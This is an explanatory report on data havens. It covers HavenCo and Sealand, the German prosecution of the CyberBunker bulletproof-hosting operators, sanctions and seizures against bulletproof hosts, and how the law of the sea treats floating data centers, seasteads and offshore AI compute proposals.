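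### The MacroMaxx problem

HavenCo's central promise would have been flawed even if the nitrogen had been real. *Welcome to Sealand. Now Bugger Off* (Garfinkel, 2000), a Wired cover story, illustrated the promise with an imaginary customer of 2005 called MacroMaxx. The company stores its email only on Sealand, so when an official arrives with a subpoena, the executives can truthfully say the email is not on the premises. A guest on WNYC's radio program *Stranger Than Paradise* told a similar story about the energy company Enron, in which Sealand responds to an American subpoena by throwing the computers into the ocean.

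But a court can get the email without sending anyone to Sealand. MacroMaxx does business in the court's territory, so the court has jurisdiction over the company and can order it to retrieve the email and hand it over. The company can do this because its staff use that email from their desks every day. If the executives refuse, the court can hold them in contempt and even imprison them until they comply.

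People who hide money offshore have run into the same problem. Grimmelmann cites a 1999 American case in which the operators of a Ponzi scheme had put money into a foreign trust. The trust's terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring the money home. The appeals court found that they were still in control and upheld the contempt finding.

MacroMaxx could escape by truly giving up control of its email, but then it could no longer use it. Throwing the servers into the sea would also destroy the company's own records, and a government that only wanted the material offline would get what it wanted. The remaining option would be to move the whole company, including its staff, offices and bank accounts, out of the court's reach, but Sealand had no room for them.

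HavenCo's customers were still subject to national laws. Gambling sites had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and once they had, they typically rented servers there too. Another customer, which sold unauthorized accelerators for IBM's minicomputers, was happy with HavenCo's service but still had to settle a lawsuit with IBM in 2005.

The example assumes that the state demanding the data also has power over the customer. That was not true of the Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client. A group like that mainly needs a host that will not cooperate with China, and many hosts meet that requirement. By 2012 a company in Little Rock, Arkansas, was hosting the government in exile's website.

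### Why HavenCo failed

Grimmelmann used to give his internet law students a lightly fictionalized version of HavenCo and ask whether a client should invest. Most said no, and he listed their usual reasons on The Volokh Conspiracy, including that Sealand had no army to speak of. That was a weakness, but no state ever attacked HavenCo. Grimmelmann called HavenCo's failure "overdetermined" in The Laboratorium's *And We Are Live at Ars Technica* (2012), meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Some explanations still fit more of the record than others.

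Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu gave the best-known explanation of HavenCo's failure in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). As Grimmelmann summarizes it, states defeated HavenCo through the businesses it depended on, above all banks. Lackey's own conclusion partly supports this explanation, since he said that sovereignty has little value without "commercial support from banks". Yet Grimmelmann's history contains no case of a government ordering a bank or a carrier to drop HavenCo. Bankruptcy in the dot-com crash damaged its network more than any state did. State power had its clearest effect in the film dispute, when the family gave up a customer because they expected pressure that nobody had yet applied.

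Jonathan Zittrain, another internet law scholar, also pointed to intermediaries, in his case internet providers, but added that HavenCo's customers were still subject to the law where they lived. This second point, the MacroMaxx problem, fits the record better because it explains why businesses with the most to hide from a court at home had little reason to pay for a server at sea, and it doesn't require any government to have acted against HavenCo.

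Customers also had cheaper ways to get what HavenCo offered. Hate speech that is illegal in much of Europe is lawful on American servers, and many European countries allow the online gambling that the United States restricts. Professional criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card, and later hijack thousands of home computers for nothing. People who shared music illegally mostly didn't bother to hide, and Napster, which had launched a year before HavenCo, let them share files from their own computers. That left a small group of customers who needed an unusual legal system, could not find one on land and were willing to pay ten times the normal price for a slow connection.

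Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo suffered from too little law rather than too much. It had rejected every country's law except Sealand's, and Sealand's constitution gave the prince the final say as lawmaker, executive and judge. When the family took over the company, Lackey could have sued on Sealand, but any court there would have answered to them. Suing elsewhere would have required a foreign court to rule on what happened on Sealand, and Lackey expected such a case to damage Sealand's claim to sovereignty. HavenCo's founders had seen the danger, but their business plan called a breach of contract by the family unlikely because, once HavenCo had occupied the platform, "we will control Sealand".

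This explains how HavenCo's founders lost the company better than it explains why the business failed. By the time of the takeover, after more than two years in business, HavenCo was barely covering its cash costs with about ten customers. An honest court on Sealand might have got Lackey his money, but it would not have brought in more business or made the connection faster. The lack of law may have made weak demand worse, because customers could not be sure the family would keep allowing what HavenCo had promised. Tan's proposal was lawful on Sealand as far as anyone knew, but the family could still reject it on an adviser's recommendation.

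## Bulletproof hosting and the prosecution of the CyberBunker operators

HavenCo offered its customers a different set of laws and turned away spammers and hackers. A bulletproof hosting provider rents out servers on the promise that it will ignore complaints and legal demands. It seldom claims to be exempt from the law, and its servers are usually in ordinary countries whose criminal law covers them. It relies on hiding its location, refusing to answer, and how long police take to get help from another country.

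*Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines a bulletproof host as a provider that "knowingly and intentionally markets and leases" its infrastructure to cybercriminals. Increasingly, these hosts resell space from legitimate companies, which may not know who is using it. In the CyberBunker case, German courts had to decide how much a host must know before it shares the guilt for its customers' crimes.

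### The bunker at Traben-Trarbach

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, described the business in detail in BGH (2023), its judgment on the appeals. From about 2000 the main defendant, a Dutchman, ran a data center in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. Firefighters putting out a fire there discovered an ecstasy laboratory. This drew the Dutch authorities' attention to him, and he decided to continue in Germany. In June 2013 a Dutch foundation that he chaired bought a 13-hectare former military site at Traben-Trarbach, on the Moselle, from the German state. Its bunker had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms.

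CyberBunker looked like a data haven, and its members shared some of the cypherpunks' politics. The courts found that they wanted to earn a living but also to let people use the internet free from state control. But they hid their presence in Germany rather than claiming to be outside its jurisdiction. Their website suggested that the servers were still in the Netherlands. A Dutch shell company held most of the network addresses, so police who looked one up found that company's name.

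Customers did not have to identify themselves, and they paid more than 90% of the rent in bitcoin. CyberBunker said it would host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and would keep customers online "no matter what". It received a steady stream of abuse complaints, mostly from private organizations that track crime on the internet. Staff left about 80% of them unread and usually ignored the rest. When they did reply, they falsely said the abuse would stop, while assuring the customer that they would try to keep the site running.

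The operators answered police inquiries deliberately late or not at all. After one inquiry about a drug market, the main defendant destroyed the hard drive in question. After another, an employee told the authorities that the data was already gone because the customer had not paid.

The operators were more careful with the carrier that connected the bunker to the internet. In the few cases where they switched off a server after repeated complaints, they did so because the carrier might otherwise have blocked their IP addresses or the whole bunker.

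Police had pursued individual customers of CyberBunker for years before they raided the host itself. In October 2014, Dutch investigators took action against a cannabis market hosted by CyberBunker, and in May 2019 the authorities seized a server belonging to Wall Street Market, a much larger drug market. On 26 September 2019, about 600 police officers raided CyberBunker and seized 403 servers, according to *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021).

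The trial court calculated that 83.86% of customers had used their servers for crime. The BGH rejected this figure because the trial court had counted servers rather than customers and had assumed that the share on the day of the raid held for six years. It still accepted that criminal activity took up the great majority of the rented space. This would not have been apparent from CyberBunker's public websites. Kopp and colleagues found archived copies of 468 websites hosted there. Of these, 152 were blogs filled with automatically generated text to attract visitors, 112 were unused addresses, and only 33 fell into the drugs category. The researchers' method relied on ordinary domain names, which darknet markets don't use.

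### The Trier verdict

On 13 December 2021 the Trier Regional Court convicted all eight defendants of membership in a criminal organization. The main defendant received five years and nine months in prison. Six others, including two of his sons and his partner, received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months. The eighth, who had first come to the bunker as an intern, received a one-year suspended sentence. The court did not convict anyone of founding the organization, because the main defendant had founded it in the Netherlands before the period covered by the charges.

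Prosecutors had also charged the eight defendants with aiding almost 250,000 crimes by customers and by people who traded on customers' sites, but the court acquitted all eight of these charges. It did find that 243,786 offenses had taken place on three platforms while CyberBunker hosted them. Nearly all were drug sales on Wall Street Market, worth about €41 million in total. The market's operators were paying CyberBunker €3,735 a month by the end.

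The raid on the host led police to few of its customers. *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021), a translated newspaper article, reported 227 follow-up cases against customers. Prosecutors had to drop most of them because they could not identify the customers.

### What a host has to know

Both sides appealed. The defendants wanted the membership convictions overturned, and the prosecutors wanted convictions for aiding. On 12 September 2023, in case 3 StR 306/22, the BGH upheld both the convictions and the acquittals.

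Under German law, an aider must intend to help and must have in mind the essential features of the crime, meaning what kind of wrong it is and what it is directed against. The aider doesn't need to know the details or be certain of the crime, as long as they think it possible and accept it. CyberBunker's staff knew that most customers were probably doing something illegal, and they didn't care what it was. The judges held that a willingness to help with any crime at all was too vague to meet the requirement.

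The aider must also have this knowledge at the time of helping. In the charged cases, the court could not show that the main defendant had known early enough:

| Customer | Last crime covered by the charges | When the main defendant found out | What happened to the hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis market | 24 August 2014 | 26 August 2014 | He continued it |
| Botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | An attempted act of computer sabotage | 13 December 2016, from a complaint | He switched the servers off at once |
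| Two online drug shops | 23 October 2017 | Possibly not until 30 October 2017 | It continued |
| Forum selling drugs, forged documents and stolen data | February 2018 | Never, as far as the court could establish | The forum had moved elsewhere |
| Wall Street Market | 2 May 2019 | After the authorities seized a server that day | It had ended |

The membership convictions survived because they depended on the group's purpose. Under Section 129 of the German criminal code, a criminal organization needs more than two people, a lasting structure and a shared interest beyond each member's profit. It must also aim at crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. Renting out servers without knowing their contents was not such a crime. But CyberBunker's policy was to keep hosting customers even after it learned of specific crimes, and to help them avoid the authorities. Doing so for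 a known drug market would be aiding drug dealing. The judges found that the organization aimed at such crimes, so its members were guilty whether or not prosecutors could prove that any of them had committed one.

The defense argued that hosting is an ordinary, neutral service. German courts protect normal professional activity, so a supplier who merely suspects a customer of crime is guilty of aiding only if the risk is so high that the supplier is in effect choosing to support someone evidently inclined to crime. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that CyberBunker's services were not neutral, because CyberBunker combined them with concealment and aimed them at customers whom lawful hosts turned away.

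Under a rule that comes from the European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce, a host is also not responsible for what its customers store unless it actually knows about the illegal content or activity. Suspicion is not enough. The judges said this did not help CyberBunker because the rule protects only passive, technical storage, and CyberBunker did much more than store data. They added that its staff would already know about the crimes the organization aimed at.

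The prosecutors did win on one point, confiscation. The trial court had refused to confiscate much of the bunker's equipment, partly because it could not link each item to a particular crime. The BGH sent this back for a new decision, holding that all of the data center's equipment had served the membership offense. It likewise held that the trial court should have counted all of the roughly €1.03 million traced to one bank account as criminal proceeds, including rent from customers who had done nothing illegal.

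### The new offense for trading platforms

The judges refused to relax the rules on intent for cybercrime, saying that any such change was up to lawmakers. Germany's parliament had just made it a crime to operate an internet trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes, under Section 127 of the criminal code, in force since 1 October 2021. Lawmakers were worried about operators who avoid finding out what their users sell, so prosecutors no longer have to show that the operator knew about any particular kind of sale. The law could not apply to CyberBunker's operators because they had acted before it took effect.

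In *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*, a summary of the ruling, the law professor Christoph Safferling reports the court's view that lawmakers had already dealt with any gaps through Section 127. For hosts this seems only partly true. A host that knows it is renting servers to a criminal market could now be guilty of aiding the operation of the market, even if it doesn't know about any sales. But CyberBunker's staff had not known that Wall Street Market was on their servers, so on the same facts today they would probably still be acquitted of aiding it.

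### Carriers, sanctions and seized domains

Prosecutors could try CyberBunker's operators because the operators lived and worked in Germany. Other attempts to stop bulletproof hosts have mostly targeted their connections, money or websites, and the hosts have often found replacements.

The best-known disconnection, that of the hosting company McColo in San Jose, California, happened without a court order. McColo's customers controlled some of the world's largest spam networks. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs showed evidence of this to the two main carriers that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off. Spam worldwide fell by half or more almost immediately. A few days later McColo got back online through another carrier, long enough for the operators of one spam network to move their controls to Russia. Within months, spam had returned to about its earlier level.

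Complaints often force bulletproof hosts to change carriers, and researchers look for such changes to identify these hosts. But Kopp and colleagues checked routing records from June 2013 until the raid and found that CyberBunker had kept the same carriers throughout. The threat of disconnection had made it drop a few customers, so stricter carriers could probably have made it drop more.

The United States and its allies have also used sanctions, which freeze a host's assets and bar citizens and companies of the sanctioning country from doing business with it. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host. To get around the sanctions, Aeza's leaders rebranded and used Hypercore, a newly registered British company, to move their infrastructure, the Dallas Express reported. On 19 November the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, according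 to Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia jointly sanction Russian cybercrime service providers*.

On the same day, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a host in St. Petersburg. American prosecutors had already obtained a sealed indictment against it in December 2024, which a court unsealed in July 2026. *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* (U.S. Department of Justice) summarizes the charges, which include conspiracy and aiding computer fraud. Prosecutors say criminals using Media Land and a related company targeted 42 victims in 21 states, causing more than $62 million in losses. Some of Media Land's equipment was in the United States, Finland and the Netherlands, where police could seize it. But the three individual defendants are Russian, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The case has not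 come to trial.

In October 2026 the FBI seized the website of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host. Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers had tracked to bulletproof hosts that year, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine had advertised an extra service for customers who attracted an official request, in which it would move them to a shell company with no apparent connection to it and switch their server back on. The FBI did not take all of Virtualine's servers, and the department said that Virtualine was still hosting a site used to sell sexual images of children.

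Nobody seems to have systematically measured how quickly sanctioned hosts recover. The closest evidence concerns websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline, many of which police seized in December 2022 and May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that some operators gave up but many tried to return promptly, and that those who returned got new sites running faster after the second wave of seizures than after the first. A host has more equipment to move than a website does, but CISA warns that it can get a new network number within two to five business days and move its addresses there, which defeats filters that block the old number.

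CyberBunker did not reopen after the raid, since the police had its hardware and its leaders were in custody. The operators of the forum for drugs and forged documents, however, regularly changed hosts to cover their tracks, sometimes every day, and had rented from CyberBunker for only about five months in total. Closing one host is unlikely to stop such customers for long.

### The risk to neutral hosts

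Many lawful hosts also avoid looking at what their customers store, and some keep as few records as possible to protect customers' privacy. If courts convicted hosts for having only a general suspicion that customers were committing crimes, these hosts would have to monitor everyone or refuse controversial customers. The BGH's rule avoids most of this danger. A host that acts when it learns of a specific crime and obeys valid orders has little in common with CyberBunker, even if it also does not inspect what its customers store.

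The charge of membership in a criminal organization is harder to limit to hosts like CyberBunker. Its bookkeeper received three years, although the court could not establish that she knew of any specific crime. She knew the business model and accepted that it would help drug dealers. The charge also required a shared interest beyond making money, and the judges cited the members' political aim of keeping internet use free from state control as part of the evidence for one. That aim is lawful, and many privacy services share it. CyberBunker differed from them because its policy was to keep serving customers whose crimes it knew about. A court that applied the ruling without requiring such a policy could endanger hosts that have done nothing wrong.

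Some German scholars worry instead that the rule on aiding is too lenient. The BGH cites Bernd Schünemann and Luís Greco, who would not require an aider to have such a definite crime in mind in cases of this kind. Under the existing rule, a host is safer from a charge of aiding if it leaves complaints unread. The CyberBunker operators could still be convicted on the organization charge, but that charge requires at least three people, so one or two people who ran a bulletproof host without reading complaints might escape both charges.

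The rules on intent protect a host only from conviction. Police can seize a server without proving that its owner committed a crime, and governments can impose sanctions without a trial. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* describes such a seizure from Autistici/Inventati, an activist-run Italian provider of private email and web hosting. The case raised questions about how far American terrorism sanctions can reach into Europe's internet infrastructure.

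## Ships, platforms and seasteads under the law of the sea

German police could raid CyberBunker because it stood on German soil. At sea, which state can act against a data center depends on its distance from shore and how the law classifies it. The flag state governs a ship almost everywhere, even off another country's coast, but the coastal state governs any artificial island or installation within 200 nautical miles of its shore.

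Most of these rules come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines none of the three terms. The United States has never joined the convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law.

### Ship, island or installation

National laws fill the gap with their own definitions. In the United States, *33 USC 1601* (1977), part of a law on avoiding collisions, defines a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". In 2013 the US Supreme Court read nearly the same words in another statute more narrowly, holding that a floating house in a Florida marina was not a vessel. Although tugs had towed it long distances, the Court held that a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things over water. Under that test, a barge that leaves the shipyard full of servers and then stays in one place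 for ten years might or might not be a vessel.

McDonough Monroy (2023), in *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises*, bases the distinction between ships and platforms on whether the structure can navigate, alone or with help from other vessels. The Seasteading Institute's *Seasteads Compliant with International Maritime Conventions* (2020) bases it on whether the structure is attached to the seabed. The institute promotes seasteads, permanent settlements on the water that are usually meant to govern themselves. Its guide treats a seastead as voyaging if it drifts on currents under control or holds its position with thrusters. On either view, the builder has some choice, since leaving off the anchor makes a platform look more like a ship.

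| Where it floats | If it is a ship | If it is an artificial island or installation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 nautical miles | Coastal state, which must allow innocent passage | Coastal state |
| 12 to 200 nautical miles | Flag state, except on matters such as natural resources and pollution | Coastal state, if the purpose is commercial |
| Farther out, fixed to a coastal state's continental shelf | Does not apply | Coastal state |
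| Elsewhere on the high seas | Flag state | Probably the state that built or authorized it |

The exclusive economic zone matters most, because many builders have assumed that they are free of the coastal state's control beyond 12 miles. Article 56 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the coastal state sovereign rights over the zone's natural resources and over producing energy from its water, currents and winds. Article 60 gives the state control over commercial platforms in the zone and over artificial islands built for any purpose. The state can also declare a safety zone of up to 500 meters around these structures and keep ships out of it.

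The law is less clear when a foreign ship stays in the exclusive economic zone to process data. No article gives the coastal state authority over this activity, and none clearly gives the ship a right to remain there for it. Article 59 provides only that the states involved should resolve such conflicts fairly, in light of all the interests at stake. A coastal state that objected would probably argue that a ship moored for years has become an installation.

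Article 87 gives states the freedom to build on the high seas, provided they show due regard for other users of the sea. States also hold the right to sail ships under their flags. A company can use either right only through a state.

The convention does not directly specify which state governs an installation on the high seas. McDonough Monroy infers from Articles 208 and 214 that it is the state responsible for putting the installation in place. The inference is weak, because those articles concern pollution from seabed activities and structures already under a coastal state's jurisdiction. But without it, no state would govern the installation, and states have shown little sign of accepting that.

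A platform that is not a state has no sovereignty to claim, and Sealand's experience suggests that it is hard to persuade anyone that a platform is a state. The same problem remains if Article 89's ban on claiming the high seas does not apply to seasteads, as a seasteader might argue, because the claim covers only the deck and not the water beneath it.

### What a flag provides

Under Article 91 of the United Nations convention, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, but there must be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship and allows the ship only one flag. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registration has really changed. In return for this jurisdiction, Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical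 and social matters. The state must keep a register, have the ship surveyed, and make sure qualified officers are in charge.

The genuine link requirement was a response to flags of convenience. Countries such as Panama and Liberia register ships whose owners and crews have no other connection with them, usually for modest fees and taxes. A 1986 treaty would have spelled out what the link required, but too few states joined for it to take effect. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement exists to make flag states do their duty, and that other countries cannot ignore a flag because the link is weak. If they think a flag state is neglecting a ship, Article 94 lets them report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

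An Irish company could therefore put its servers on a Panamanian ship, and other states would have to respect the registration. Registration can give a ship considerable protection. The ITLOS speech *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (2026) describes the case of the *Norstar*, a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. Italy suspected tax fraud and had Spain arrest the ship in port at Palma de Mallorca. In 2019 the tribunal ruled for Panama, finding that supplying fuel at sea is part of the freedom of navigation.

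No Italian officer had boarded the *Norstar* at sea, but the tribunal's ruling covered more than arrests there. It held that states may not extend their own laws to lawful activities that foreign ships carry out on the high seas. Seven judges dissented. The ruling narrows the wide discretion that the *Lotus* judges had allowed states.

A data center could try to rely on the *Norstar* case. Suppose that Germany made it a crime to train a certain kind of AI model anywhere, then arrested the operator of a Panamanian computing ship when the ship called at Hamburg. Panama could cite *Norstar*. Germany could answer that computing, unlike refueling, does not help ships sail, though Article 92's exclusive jurisdiction is not limited to navigation. Germany would have a stronger case if it prosecuted the operator for selling the service to people in Germany, because that conduct takes place partly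 in Germany.

A flag of convenience also protects a ship only as far as the state behind it is willing to. *U.S. Tanker Boardings Appear Consistent with International Law*, an opinion article in The Maritime Executive, reports from its writer's experience that such states commonly agree when another country asks to board one of their ships. They can also withdraw the flag. *Panama Moves to Revoke Registry from Three Tankers Sanctioned by U.S.*, also in The Maritime Executive, reports that Panama moved to expel three tankers from its registry in October 2026, days after the United States had sanctioned them. A registry that earns money from thousands of ordinary ships has little reason to risk angering the United States to protect a few barges carrying computer chips.

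### Why no flag is worse

A ship's immunity from boarding comes from its flag state, so a seasteader who distrusts all governments and chooses to fly no flag would lose that immunity. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. A ship that flies two flags and switches between them for convenience can also lose its nationality.

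A vessel can easily be treated as stateless. In 2024, an American appeals court upheld the convictions of two men whom the US Coast Guard had caught off Ecuador in a speedboat with at least 1,000 kilograms of cocaine (Nguyen, 2024). They said the boat was Ecuadorian. Ecuador neither confirmed nor denied this, so American law treated the boat as stateless.

States disagree about what a state may do after boarding a stateless vessel. The United States takes a broad view, and in *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa* (2021) a federal appeals court held that prosecuting drug traffickers seized aboard such a vessel violated no recognized principle of international law. According to CIMSEC's *Why Do Nations Voluntarily Limit Their Jurisdictional Reach Over Stateless Vessels?*, other states want some further connection to the vessel or the people on it before they apply their own law. McDonough Monroy writes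 that a stateless platform would "undoubtedly" be open to enforcement by every state, which is too confident given that disagreement. The American cases also rest on a drug statute, so to prosecute someone for running servers on a stateless barge, the United States would need a law that covers that conduct.

Even so, a flagless operator would be vulnerable, because no flag state would protest if a navy boarded. The sanctioned oil tanker *Bella 1* was falsely flying Guyana's flag when American forces began pursuing it in the Caribbean, and it registered with Russia before they seized it in January 2026. CNA's *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026) says that seizing it under the false flag would have been unremarkable. The Russian registration, however, set off a serious dispute about whether the seizure was lawful. Dozens of other tankers have reportedly switched to the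 Russian flag since.

A data haven could copy them and look for a flag state willing to confront the United States. It would then be under Russian law and depend on the Russian government's goodwill, which would reassure few customers.

A state that seizes a ship can't always keep it or its cargo. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) reports that the US government lost a forfeiture claim in federal court in Washington about a year after taking the tanker. For a data center, a year in custody might still be as bad as forfeiture, because its customers would have left and its chips would have aged.

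### How Europe dealt with pirate radio

Governments have already dealt with offshore radio, an industry that went to sea to escape regulation. From 1958, ships anchored off northern Europe broadcast pop music and advertisements to countries whose governments restricted commercial radio. Most flew flags of convenience and stayed outside territorial waters, which in many places were only three miles wide.

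The Netherlands treated a broadcasting ship and a broadcasting platform very differently. Radio Veronica had been broadcasting from a ship since 1960. In 1964 a rival group built REM Island, a steel platform on legs off Noordwijk, for radio and television. Parliament passed a law extending Dutch rules to installations on the continental shelf, and in December, a few months after the first broadcasts, police and sailors landed on REM Island and shut it down. Veronica continued for almost ten more years, until Dutch law cut off its support on land. The platform was attached to a seabed over which the Netherlands already claimed rights, while the ship had a foreign flag.

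Governments mostly acted against broadcasting stations on ships by targeting their suppliers. In 1965 the Council of Europe opened an agreement whose members promised to punish anyone within their jurisdiction who helped an offshore station, whether by supplying or repairing it, making its programs or buying advertisements. Governments didn't have to board the ships, because the stations' staff, food and income came from shore. Britain's version took effect in August 1967, and most British stations had closed by then.

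Radio Caroline moved its supply operation to the Netherlands, which had not yet banned supplying offshore stations, and lasted with long interruptions until 1990. The supply bans destroyed most of the industry, but Caroline survived as long as it did partly because the countries around the North Sea had not acted together.

Dutch officials boarded Caroline's ship and removed its equipment in 1989, five years before Article 109 of the convention gave several states the right to board and arrest offshore broadcasters. The article took effect when the convention came into force, which *High Seas Navigation* dates to November 1994.

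Article 109 could not cover a data center, because a computer that sends an answer to one paying customer over a satellite link is not broadcasting to the general public. States would have to amend the convention or write a new treaty, and most would first have to agree that some kind of computing was as objectionable as unauthorized broadcasting.

Countries could extend the supply bans to computing much more easily, since each needs only its ordinary authority over its own territory and people. Balloun (2015), a law review article on seasteads, describes an American precedent. In the 1940s, Congress responded to gambling ships anchored off the American coast by prohibiting Americans from running them and banning the boats that carried gamblers out from shore.

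A computing ship would also need staff, spare parts and paying customers. But while radio stations had to stay close to their listeners and casinos to their gamblers, a computing ship could serve Germany from the South Pacific and take on supplies wherever the local government tolerates it. A ban by a few neighboring countries would work less well than it did in the North Sea, unless they included the countries that make the chips. The export rules on chips, which a later section covers, are the closest thing to such a ban today.

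### Rose Island, the Thai seastead and the *Satoshi*

Few people have tried to live beyond the law at sea, and the best-known attempts took place fairly close to land. In the 1960s the Italian engineer Giorgio Rosa built a platform of about 400 square meters off Rimini, about 500 meters outside Italy's territorial sea, which was then six nautical miles wide. On 1 May 1968 he declared it an independent republic, with Esperanto as its official language. Italian police occupied it less than two months later, and the navy blew it up in February 1969.

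Sealand had declared independence only eight months before Rose Island and is still standing. The law does not explain the difference very well, because both platforms stood just outside a narrow territorial sea, their founders were citizens of the nearest state, and no other country recognized either of them. Britain decided that Bates was doing no real harm, while Italy sent in the police. The exclusive economic zone did not yet exist, so Italy's right to act was less clear than it would be now. Today the site is well inside Italian waters.

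The law was much clearer by 2019, when the American bitcoin investor Chad Elwartowski and his partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small cabin on a floating column off Phuket. The company Ocean Builders had put it there and planned to sell more. The cabin was inside Thailand's exclusive economic zone, where structures of this kind need Thai permission, but the couple thought they were safe because they were about 13 nautical miles out. In April the Thai navy towed the cabin ashore. The couple had already fled, facing an accusation of threatening Thailand's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty.

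That accusation was far out of proportion to two people in a cabin. Thailand could have relied on Article 60 alone. DSM Observer's *Seasteading provides an illuminating look at interpretation of law* (2020), written for the deep-sea mining industry, uses the seasteaders as an example of how the public can come to accept contradictory readings of the convention. The mistake in this case was to assume that the high seas begin where the territorial sea ends, when they begin another 188 miles out.

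Some seasteaders had already concluded that they needed a host government. In 2017 the Seasteading Institute signed a memorandum with the government of French Polynesia about a floating settlement under special rules in a sheltered lagoon, but the plan lapsed after local opposition.

Ocean Builders moved to Panama and in 2020 helped buy a used cruise ship, the *Pacific Dawn*, for a reported $9.5 million. The buyers renamed it the *Satoshi*, after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and planned to moor it near Panama City as a floating community for people who worked in cryptocurrency. Panama would accept it only as a ship, so the owners had to keep up a crew and certificates as if it carried passengers on cruises. They then could not find an insurer and gave up in December 2020, before any residents had moved in. The ship eventually went back to ordinary cruising.

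The *Satoshi* project failed without any government stopping it. Although its owners had a real flag and a friendly coastal state, the rules for ships made the project too expensive and too hard to insure. A floating data center would have fewer people to keep safe, which should lower its costs and make it easier to insure. But its chips could be worth far more than a secondhand cruise ship, so its lenders would probably insist on insurance.

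### Google's patent and the Del Complex barge

Google has owned a patent on a "water-based data center" since 2009. It describes containers full of computers on a floating platform, with wave machines for power and seawater for cooling. The design was meant to save on electricity and bring the computers closer to users. The patent places the platform roughly three to seven miles from shore, which in the United States is inside the territorial sea, although commentators at the time imagined Google sailing away from governments. When Google barges appeared in San Francisco Bay and in Maine in 2013, Google said they were for showing visitors new technology, though many people had guessed that they were data centers.

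The most explicit plan for an AI data haven at sea appeared at the end of October 2023, just after President Biden ordered companies to report on their training of the most powerful AI models. Del Complex, a self-described AI research company, announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge in international waters with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its own security force and the status of a "sovereign nation state". The post got over two million views. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* discussed the plan at length before concluding that the company was probably not real. McDonough Monroy, a specialist in the law of the sea, took the plan as genuine.

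The barge was fictional. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* traced the project to Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer. Del Complex calls itself an "alternate reality corporation", and its website had AI-generated pictures with garbled text, including one of women in hazmat suits eating salad with giant fork-spoons. Del Complex sold clothing and digital collectibles. Crispin would answer Vice's questions only in character as a Del Complex researcher.

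Crispin later objected to being called a satirist. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*, he insisted that Del Complex was "a legally recognized corporation" where he worked full-time. It had also run a real recruitment campaign on LinkedIn. Both may well be true, since an artist can register a company and advertise a job, but neither shows that a barge exists, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

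The design would not have worked as first announced either. Data Center Dynamics estimated that the barge would need about 100 megawatts, but that figure fits 10,000 servers with eight chips each. 10,000 chips would need closer to 13 megawatts before cooling. Generating that much solar power would still take around 65,000 square meters of panels in full midday sun, or about nine soccer fields, and several times that area to run through the night. Del Complex later added gas and steam turbines to the plan, which would need regular fuel deliveries.

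If built, the barge would have been a ship with a flag, a ship without one, or an installation under the jurisdiction of the state that deployed it. McDonough Monroy finds no route to statehood in any of these cases. The proposal was also based on a misunderstanding of Biden's order, the rule it was meant to avoid. The order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, applied to companies, so it would still have applied to an American company with its chips at sea. McDonough Monroy advises Del Complex to register in a country that shares its outlook, which would have made the barge an ordinary ship with a sympathetic regulator.

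### The computing platforms funded in 2026

Companies are now putting AI chips on the ocean, mainly for access to power. The best funded is Panthalassa, of Portland, Oregon. In May 2026 it raised $140 million in a round led by Peter Thiel (Rogelberg 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). By August it was seeking another $225 million at a valuation of about $2 billion (袁 2026, *马斯克上天之后，AI算力又瞄准了大海*). Thiel had earlier supported seasteading, as Energy Digital's *Panthalassa* notes.

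Panthalassa's latest vessel, the Ocean-3, was about to put to sea off Washington State in early December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* describes a steel hull 170 feet long and 25 feet wide. Waves push seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water drives a turbine on its way out. The vessel has no engine, propeller or anchor. It steers using the motion of the waves and a shape at the bottom of the hull that works as an underwater sail. It sends data by satellite.

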